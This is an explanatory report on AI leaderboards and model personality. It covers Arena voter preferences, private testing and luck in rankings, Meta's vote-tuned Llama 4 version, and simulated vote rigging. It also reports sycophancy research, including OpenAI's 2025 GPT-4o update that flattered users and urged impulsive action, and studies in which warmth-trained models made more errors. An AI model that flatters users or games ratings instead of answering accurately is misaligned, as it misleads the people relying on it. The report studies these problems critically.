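A draft paper by Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, is the most detailed study of what Arena voters choose. Caoui collected 241,768 votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, then matched them with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index and with features of each answer, such as its length, tables, bold text and reading difficulty. Caoui also used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to label the tone of each answer as positive, neutral or negative, and separately as assertive, tentative or neutral. The main estimates use 85,257 observations.

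Caoui uses the same kind of statistical model that Zou used for subscription plans, but lets the effect of each feature vary with the prompt and the voter.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, repeated the exercise but also had another model, GLM 5.2, score the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, so they could compare equally accurate answers. The table converts both sets of coefficients into the share of votes an answer with each feature would win against an otherwise identical one, when the voter has average tastes and picks one of the two.

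| Feature of the answer | Caoui | Fradkin and colleagues, at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Its model scores 10 points higher on the index | 58% | 53% |
| One standard deviation longer | 67% | 60% |
| Contains a table | 55% | 54% |
| Contains emoji | 52% | 52% |
| Positive rather than neutral tone | 51% | 51% |
| Negative rather than neutral tone | 42% | 50% |
| Assertive rather than neutral | 49% | 49% |
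| Tentative rather than neutral | 45% | 48% |

The two studies measured length differently, so those two figures are not directly comparable. Both studies also used the same public votes and the same model, gpt-oss-20b, to label tone. If it misjudged what sounds tentative, both results would be less reliable.

Voters clearly favour models with high benchmark scores. Part of that preference comes from accuracy, which may be why the advantage is smaller when accuracy is equal. A positive tone has a small effect on average. In a simpler version of Caoui's analysis, which doesn't let tastes vary with the prompt, it wins about 55% of votes. Voters generally like a positive tone in conversation and advice, but in coding it makes little difference or loses a few votes.

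The effect of formatting also depends on the task. Tables help most when people are looking something up or want practical guidance, but can lose votes when people want help with writing. Models that score higher on coding benchmarks get more votes on coding and mathematics prompts, but fewer on at least half of the prompts about writing, casual conversation and looking things up. Caoui suggests that better coding may come at the expense of fluency. Models that score well on coding tests may also differ from the others in ways that nobody measured.

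Among models with the same benchmark score, voters liked reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, less than other models. Caoui attributes this to slow responses, but that explanation looks doubtful. The Arena data contain no response times, and Scale, which did measure them, found that slower answers did better. Voters may instead dislike something about how reasoning models write.

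Between the two periods, the average length of the models' answers rose from 563 to 995 tokens, and the number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18. The share of answers with emoji rose from 2% in 2024 to 15% in 2025, while the share of tentative answers fell from 16% to 14%. Voters reward most of these changes. Companies might have made them to win votes or to please their own users, who may like the same things.

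### Large mistakes and small ones

Accuracy matters more to voters than any of the style features, but mainly when an answer is badly wrong. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer scoring 7 out of 10 for accuracy beats an otherwise identical one scoring 3 about 73% of the time. A perfect answer beats one scoring 7 only 57% of the time, a smaller advantage than an answer gets from being one standard deviation longer.

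That is a reasonable way to vote if the missing three points are trivial, but a voter who doesn't know the subject has missed the most important error if they include the wrong dose of a medicine.

The analysis also suggests that 16% of voters give accuracy no weight. This figure partly reflects the team's assumption that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. When the team dropped that assumption, the data fitted just as well with 10% of voters mildly preferring inaccuracy. Errors by GLM 5.2, which judged accuracy, could also make voters look indifferent to it. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GLM 5.2 about 81% of the time on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high.

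Even someone who judges accuracy perfectly learns little about a model from one answer. Differences between models' averages explain only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the rest is variation among answers from the same model. Choosing between two assistants after asking each one question therefore depends heavily on luck.

In September 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes. It could correct for some of the small errors that voters miss, if its fact-checking is more accurate than the voters'.

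### The penalty for sounding unsure

In Caoui's estimates, voters prefer a plain statement to either an assertive or a tentative one. The coefficient is −0.044 for an assertive answer and −0.215 for a tentative one, and a tentative answer beats an assertive one about 46% of the time. The penalty for sounding tentative appeared in every kind of task.

The "tentative" label covers words such as "might", general disclaimers and "I don't know", whether or not the doubt is justified, so this result doesn't show that voters punish honesty about uncertainty. Caoui's data don't distinguish between "the capital of France might be Paris", which deserves to lose votes, and "this rash might be an allergy, but I can't tell without seeing it", which may be exactly right.

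Some tentative answers probably lost because they were worse. When Fradkin and colleagues compared equally accurate answers, the coefficient was −0.10, about half the size of Caoui's. The two analyses also differ in other ways, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference. Fradkin and colleagues' estimates also imply that more than a third of voters prefer the tentative answer, although that share is very uncertain.

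Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* provides separate evidence of a penalty of similar size. It covers a board where paid members of the public vote, and a language model scored how well each answer's confidence matched its grounds. Each standard deviation of better calibration multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 0.91. An answer one standard deviation better calibrated than an otherwise equal rival would therefore win about 48% of votes.

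These effects change a model's overall rating only slightly. A coefficient of −0.215 corresponds to a loss of about 37 rating points, but only if all of the model's answers are tentative and all of its rival's are neutral. A model that hedged in 30% of its answers instead of 15% would lose about six points, or three on the estimate by Fradkin and colleagues. Either loss could still change the order of two closely matched models.

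### How much of the progress was intelligence?

Caoui also asks how much better off users were with the models of July 2025 than with those of July 2024. The paper's headline result is that improvements in intelligence account for 61% of the gain, with better style accounting for the rest. To get there, Caoui gives each model a value *u* for its expected answers and calculates the value of a whole set of models as:

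ln(exp(*u*₁) + exp(*u*₂) + exp(*u*₃) + …)

For people who choose the best model for each prompt, this value rose from 4.60 to 6.35, an increase of 1.75, or 38%. Caoui calculates that it would have risen to 5.66 if all the 2025 models had written in the average style of 2024. Caoui attributes this smaller increase of 1.06, which is 61% of the total increase, to intelligence. The share due to intelligence is 71% for coding and 68% for mathematics, but only 56% for practical guidance. For people who stay with one company, the overall share is 58%.

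The 61% describes one year of progress. It doesn't mean that intelligence accounts for 61% of a typical vote.

The 1.06 credited to intelligence also includes the entry of new models, as Caoui states in the notes to the results. Caoui lists 11 models for 2024 and 22 for 2025. In the formula above, doubling the number of equally good models adds ln 2, or 0.69, even if no model has improved. That is about two-thirds of the 1.06. Without it, better capabilities contribute about 0.37 and better style about 0.69. People may benefit from having more models to choose from, but that benefit is separate from any improvement in the models themselves.

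Caoui also counts length as style, which biases the result the other way. If answers grew longer partly because they included more correct information, the share for intelligence should be higher. Style seems to matter more for advice than for code. This comparison between tasks is more believable than the overall split because all the tasks use the same two lists of models.

Caoui puts the total gain at about $37 per user per month by applying the 38% increase to a survey estimate that the average American user got $98 of value a month in 2024. The dollar figure therefore has the same problem with the number of models.

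### Boards with different voters

Caoui describes Arena's visitors as a specialised group that includes researchers, engineers and early adopters. Coding and mathematics make up 21% of their English-language prompts, a much larger share than among ChatGPT's users. Three other boards collect blind votes from different people or in a different setting.

Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, built SEAL Showdown into its chat app. While someone is talking to a model they picked, the app occasionally offers a comparison with another model. The person can decline before seeing the answers, and the models' names stay hidden until after the vote. The conversation then continues from the winning answer. So people judge answers to questions they were already asking, instead of visiting a site to test models.

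Showdown's users are still an unusual sample. About 89% have a college degree, and their median age is 31. With style control, GPT-5 Chat leads Claude Opus 4.1 by 19 points, so it should win about 53% of votes between them. GPT-5 Chat should win only about two in three votes against o4-mini, which has the lowest score on the leaderboard.

HUMAINE used a different group of voters from Arena's. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, then weighted the results to match each country's census. Each person chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and picked a winner overall and on four qualities. All three researchers work for Prolific, which also supplied Zou's respondents and benefits if companies want more representative samples.

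Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age affected the ranking most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over.

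Age groups rank the models differently, but Prolific later reported that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge. Both findings can be true because many models are nearly tied, so a small difference in votes can change a group's ranking. If five models lie within 20 rating points, an extra three or four votes in every hundred can lift one of them from last to first among the five.

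Participants called a tie 65% of the time when comparing models on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be equally safe or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. Nearly 13% of the conversations were about health, where a wrong answer could do harm but a layperson may not notice the error.

By June 2026, HUMAINE covered 51 models. Prolific found that an answer's odds of winning were multiplied by 1.28 for each standard deviation by which it better achieved the user's goal. More flattering answers also gained votes, with a multiplier of 1.33 in the pooled data and 1.12 after Prolific accounted for the strength of each model. A language model scored both qualities after the fact, so experiments that deliberately vary a model's warmth or flattery can test this more directly.

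The French government's leaderboard, compar:IA, has collected votes since October 2024. It also hides the models' names and uses Bradley–Terry ratings. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* warns that the ranking reflects users' preferences, not factual accuracy.

In its June 2026 ranking, DeepSeek's model from March 2025 came 16th of 112, while the company's much larger model from April 2026 came 38th. Mistral took second and third place, and OpenAI's best model came 18th. A ranking of technical ability would be unlikely to put these models in that order. Mistral's models may have placed high because French users prefer how they write in French, but the ranking can't confirm that.

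### Where the boards agree

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best model for comparing the first three boards, because all of them tested it.

| | Arena | SEAL Showdown | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people vote | usually after one answer | during their own chats | after three or more turns |
| Longer answers | win more | win more | win slightly less |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | first in Caoui's estimates | first, or fourth with style control | first of 28 |

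Arena and Showdown disagree less about Gemini than its ranks suggest. With style control on, three models clearly beat Gemini on Showdown, but two of them, GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1, were released after the last votes in Caoui's data. Of the three, only Claude Sonnet 4 actually switches places with Gemini between the two leaderboards.

HUMAINE's results also partly support Showdown's correction. In June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fifth by preference on HUMAINE, but tenth on an experimental board that removes the effects of length, flattery and unsupported confidence. Prolific advises reading such shifts only as a rough guide. The correction hardly changed the ranking overall, as the two boards correlated at 0.99.

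The leaderboards disagree about reasoning models. Caoui found o3 and the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4 close to Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. On Showdown with style control, o3 was 35 points behind Gemini, and Claude's reasoning versions beat the non-reasoning ones only on harder prompts. Prolific reports that reasoning models gave strong answers but landed in the bottom half of its ranking because people found them careful and clinical. Differences in what people ask could explain some of the disagreement. HUMAINE's participants mostly wanted information, and only 2.4% of their conversations sought technical help.

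The disagreement about length is harder to explain. A long answer may seem thorough when someone votes after one exchange but become tiring by the sixth. But HUMAINE also has different voters and newer models, and it may not measure length the same way. A researcher could test the first explanation by randomly assigning people from the same group to vote after either one exchange or six.

### The best model for one person

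A ranking that matches average preferences can still be wrong for most individuals. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Garbacea, 2026) concludes that overall rankings fail to capture most users' preferences. Fradkin and colleagues also found large differences in taste. The average voter likes tables and emoji, but 42% prefer an answer without a table and 46% dislike emoji.

They used these estimates to simulate 1,000 users choosing among ten models from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but 53% of the simulated users had a different favourite. A system with access to all ten answers and perfect information about the user's tastes would pick an answer that beat Gemini's 65% of the time. The models it picked had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with Gemini's 70.

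These are predictions from old votes, and no users tried the system. Most Arena voters also can't be tracked over time, so some apparent differences between people may be the same person wanting different things on different days.

The gain is much smaller for people who must choose one model in advance, as most do when they pick an assistant. A simulated user whose favourite model was worked out from 40 blind votes would prefer that model's answers to Gemini's only 53% of the time.

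## Can a company raise its Arena rank without a better model?

Yes, a company can do this in two main ways. It can test many versions of a model on Arena and release the one that scored best, which may just have been lucky. It can also tune a model to win Arena's votes without making it better at other work. Luck adds perhaps 10 to 20 rating points at first, and that gain fades as new votes come in, but tuning can add much more.

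### Twenty-seven private versions

The most detailed evidence on private testing comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed records of about two million Arena comparisons covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They began the study because Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

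Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. Researchers collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had developed them. They traced 27 model versions to Meta, all from the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them.

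Arena gives the company each version's score privately. It defended this by pointing out that it publishes only the score of the model the company releases. Willison replied that this misses the main problem, because the company can see all the scores before choosing which version to release.

Singh and colleagues also accused Arena of offering private testing to a few preferred companies under an unstated policy. Arena, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site could handle. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. That weakens the charge of favouritism. But Arena also promised to "explicitly state" that companies may test several versions, so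 its earlier rules probably hadn't made this clear to everyone.

### How much luck is worth

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of ratings fall within 10 points of the true one. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be 20 points too high. With ten versions, it would still be about 15 points too high.

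A 20-point lead wins only about 53% of votes, but it can raise a model several places. According to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), Arena's first-place model beats its 20th-place model only 58% of the time. That is a gap of about 56 points, or about three points per place, so 20 points gained by luck could lift a model about seven places.

Luck affects a model's Arena score less as the model gets more votes. If its opponents are about as good as it is and nobody votes for a tie, the standard error of its score is roughly 350 points divided by the square root of the number of votes.

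| Votes for each version | Standard error | Average luck of the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains: about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for 10 in another. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this result depends entirely on how much the team assumed scores would vary. Arena's own simulation, which used real votes and identical versions, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method behind the table gives 14 points for that case, so Arena is right that the simulation by Singh and colleagues overstated the effect of luck.

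Cohere's researchers also tried it on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't show a real difference. That is correct, but a company that could pick the higher-scoring copy would still have gained four places.

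Now suppose the versions really differ, with true ratings that have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of about 22 points (the square root of 20² + 10²), and the best of 27 scores about 45 points above the average version. On average, 80% of that lead (20² / (20² + 10²)), or 36 points, is a real improvement, and the other 9 points are luck. Arena argues that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is a fair defence of the 36 points, as long as the version that wins Arena votes is also the best one for the company's users.

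Arena could remove the luck by discarding the private votes and testing the released model again. On average, the 9 points would disappear and the 36 would remain. If the versions had been equally good, the whole 20-point gain would disappear. If Arena instead kept 1,000 private votes and added 2,000 new ones, about a third of the luck would remain.

Hays and colleagues agree that companies can't benefit from lucky private tests if the public rating uses only new votes. But a company can release several nearly identical models and hope that one does well. In simulations based on Arena's ratings from January 2026, one extra copy raised the best rank of some models by seven or more places. To prevent this, the researchers suggest that each company rank its own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one its company had ranked above it, so an extra copy would barely improve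 the company's chances.

### Training on Arena's questions

Companies whose models appear often on Arena also see more of the questions people ask there. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models had 40.9%, but the 8.9% excludes open-weight models. Singh's team estimates that 83 of those had another 29.7%, which brings the total for open models to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

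Arena also explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. That is sensible, but it gives the companies that already lead the most data to learn from. Some of that data helps predict future questions. Singh's team found that 7.3% of the questions they saw in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

To measure how much Arena data helps, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena conversations (0%, 30% or 70%). They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

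| Arena's share of training data | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. LMArena correctly objected that the gain might not carry over to Arena itself, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but the correlation may be weaker for models trained on Arena data. The gain is still good evidence that training on Arena data can help a model do better on Arena's kind of question. A leading company would probably gain less, because its models already answer such questions well.

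The team takes the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model learned little of use outside Arena, but one multiple-choice test can't establish that. The model may have become better at answering open questions in general, which MMLU doesn't measure. Testing the three copies on open questions from another source would show whether it had.

### Two versions of Llama 4

The best-known case of tuning for votes is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta tested 27 private versions before making one public, which ranked second. That version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was different from the Maverick that people downloaded.

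In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons so that people could see what voters had preferred. It also added the version Meta had released, which placed 32nd.

A difference of 30 places is probably much larger than luck in private testing could produce. The two versions gave different answers, and voters preferred the experimental one. By Arena's measure it was the better model, although the votes don't show whether it was more accurate or more useful. The ranking misled people mainly because the model they could download was not the one that had earned second place.

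### What Arena requires now

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out its current rules. A company that wants a score before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can run a new test. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. These rules address what happened with Llama 4.

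Arena has also closed a smaller loophole. Under its rules of April 30, 2026, a company could choose its public model's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The current rules do not include that option.

Companies may still test several versions of a model privately, see the results and withdraw any version before release. Singh's team asked Arena to publish every score and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal.

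Instead, since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after its release. In its 2025 reply, Arena had proposed requiring 2,000 new votes for companies that tested more than ten versions at once. The current rules give no number and don't commit Arena to discarding the private votes. Arena can discard old votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from July 1 onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

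### Near-ties and dishonest votes

Huang and colleagues found that two of 57,477 votes decided which model came first in an older Arena ranking, where the top two were nearly tied. In those two votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing the votes moved that version of GPT-4 from second place to first.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the leader by reversing three carefully chosen votes in the same data. Putting one model ahead of another by more than the margin of error took 13 times as many votes on average across several data sets.

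Sports rankings can have the same problem. Reversing 15 of 109,892 basketball results changed which NBA team came first. The leader was much harder to change in MT-Bench, a smaller comparison of six models with prepared questions and expert judges. It took reversing 46 of 3,355 votes, or 1.4%.

Someone could also try to rig the ranking with dishonest votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated this using about 100,000 published Arena votes. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, and gains of 15 places or more took many more votes.

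The simulations didn't have to get past Arena's defences. Arena screens for bots and limits how many votes can come from one internet address, according to Singh and colleagues. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. These studies show that rigging is possible, but none found a company doing it.

### Paid by the companies it ranks

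In September 2025, Arena began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how a model performs, based on feedback from Arena's users. By June 2026, this service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. The rate had been $30 million in January. In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

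Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, but some of its customers are the companies it ranks. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* warns that even the appearance of influence could damage trust in the rankings. Arena's business depends on that trust, so it has a strong reason not to change a score for a customer. It has less reason to limit private testing, since companies pay for it and Arena has already run more than 300 tests of unreleased models.

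Arena's stated safeguards mostly protect the public ranking. It releases its code and some of its votes, and it keeps a public log of changes to its methods. Once it starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test, and it will publish the score even if the company dislikes the result. But outsiders can't check the private tests in the same way, because Arena leaves them out of the data it releases. If it published how many versions each company had tested and how many votes each version had received, readers could at least estimate how much of a new model's score might be luck.

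## How much does a model's personality matter?

AI companies tune how a model talks for their own users as well as for Arena's voters. Users call this the model's personality, meaning how warm, funny, direct, wordy or agreeable it is. Experiments show clearly that personality affects how people rate a model just after using it, mostly because people like a model that agrees with them. We have much less evidence that personality affects which assistant people keep using. Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, but how much less depends on how the company trains it.

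### Measuring warmth and agreement

Arena voters slightly prefer a positive tone, but a positive answer can be friendly, flattering or both. Researchers therefore try to measure warmth and agreement separately. For example, "I'm sorry, that sounds like an awful evening, but you owe her an apology" is warm but disagrees with the user.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as the degree to which its answers lead users to infer good intentions. They score a text's warmth by using GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how much more likely the text is after words such as "My friend said" than after words such as "The stranger said".

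*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models endorsed what users had done in personal matters. On average, 11 models did so 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

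For factual questions, researchers can add a false belief to the prompt and count how many more answers the model gets wrong. For example, they can add "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. None of these measures covers humour, which is hard to add without changing the rest of an answer.

### An update that tested well

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised virtually any idea a user had, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

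Before the launch, OpenAI had run an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no automated test for it. The company followed the users' ratings and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

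The same kind of ratings may have helped cause the problem. During training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to favor answers with higher scores. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

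Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.63. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.64. A company can therefore make its model more sycophantic just by giving users' ratings more weight, even if users' tastes don't change.

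The A/B test may have been right about the average user, despite the complaints after the launch. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 1% of them disliked the update, that would be five million people, enough to cause an outcry even while the average rating rose. OpenAI began the rollback within four days, too soon to learn whether the people who liked the flattery would tire of it. It has since committed to blocking launches over personality problems, even when A/B tests look good.

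### The model that users wanted back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 but reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that GPT-4o came back only for subscribers, some of whom had grown attached to it. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update to GPT-4o, so these customers were not asking for that version.

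In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Some of the protest was therefore about the effort of switching. The company used the feedback to change the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. That week, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

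The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. Only paying subscribers could pick their model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. And 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025 would be half a million. Still, nearly all subscribers were using other models by February.

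GPT-4o's personality clearly mattered a great deal to a minority of users. Whether it affected which assistant people kept is less clear, because the February figure leaves out anyone who had already left ChatGPT. The figure also came after OpenAI had spent months making its newer models more like GPT-4o.

### People rate agreement highly

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to measure how sycophancy affects people's opinions of a model. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how participants' scores differed when the model took their side.

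| After discussing a real conflict | Change in points | Change in % |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.43 | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 | +9% |
| Wish to use it again for similar questions | +0.61 | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |

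All of these scales have seven points, so the effects on people's opinion of the model are modest. The effect on their view of the dispute is larger. People whose model took their side became surer that they were right and thought the model was better.

Agreeing with people affected their ratings much more than a friendly tone did. In one of the imagined disputes, some replies sounded warm and human, while others sounded neutral and machine-like. The warm style did not significantly change ratings of quality or of people's wish to return. In another dispute, telling people that a human had written the reply raised its quality rating by 0.64 points, while taking their side raised it by 0.90.

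The size of these effects depends on the comparison. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed one version of the model in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. People may have rated the first version higher partly because the second one condemned them. A model that calmly set out both sides might have scored as well as the flattering one.

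In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave 500 people short conversations with three unlabelled versions of a model, in random order. One version agreed with them, one presented several perspectives, and one challenged their views. All three had the same instructions about tone and formatting. When asked which version they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

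That result makes it unlikely that a dislike of being condemned explains the whole preference. Cheng and Lee worked on both papers, so the result is not a fully independent replication. It also means that 45.4% preferred a model that didn't simply agree with them. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, while those who chose the sycophantic one were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

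People's choices here don't match what they say they want. In a separate survey of 228 people by the same team, participants valued practical information about equally from an AI and from someone close to them, but considered emotional support much less important from an AI. In a third study, though, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated it higher than the neutral one for emotional support and about the same for information. If people chose an assistant only for the help they say they want, the two models should have been about equally popular.

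More flattery doesn't always produce higher ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary model with an objective version and two deliberately sycophantic ones. The ordinary model had the highest average satisfaction, at 4.41, while the objective one scored 3.76. This suggests that a company can lose approval by removing flattery even if it can't gain any by adding more. It doesn't show that people dislike flattery, because the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic.

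People's preferences also depend on the question researchers ask. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), when people were asked only for their immediate preference, which is all a thumbs-up button records, they chose the original models' answers over those of retrained versions. When they were asked to consider self-discovery as well, they chose the retrained versions' answers more often, though not clearly more than half the time.

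### Does the appeal wear off?

Users might like a flattering model in the first conversation but find it annoying by the tenth. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned a census-matched sample of 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those assigned a model discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks.

Throughout the weeks of the study, people consistently found the sycophantic model more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. They also felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral model. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so stored memories can't explain the growth.

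By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask their friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral model. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people.

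Because the sessions were scheduled, the study can't show whether participants would have come back on their own. They also couldn't switch to another assistant, and three weeks is short compared with the months over which people form habits. Participants did continue to like the sycophantic model, so it is plausible that they would have kept using it.

Measures of actual use give that idea less support. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people were less satisfied with the objective model than with the ordinary one but exchanged about as many messages with it (3.57 per discussion, compared with 3.38). *LLMs as Oracles* tracked for three weeks how often people asked a model subjective questions about themselves and their lives. They asked these questions significantly more often over time with the sycophantic model, but not with the balanced or challenging ones. However, the three trends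 did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.99), so the rise is not evidence that sycophancy makes people return more often.

The best test would be for a company to randomly give new users one of two versions of its assistant with different personalities and count how many in each group were still using it three months later. OpenAI already runs A/B tests of this kind over shorter periods.

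### What warmth training does to accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether warmer models make more mistakes. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and gave the original and warm models the same questions.

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of these tests. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when they said they were sad.

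Benchmark scores could easily fail to show that the warm models give worse answers to sad people with mistaken beliefs about medicine. On the academic test MMLU and a set of mathematics problems, these models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

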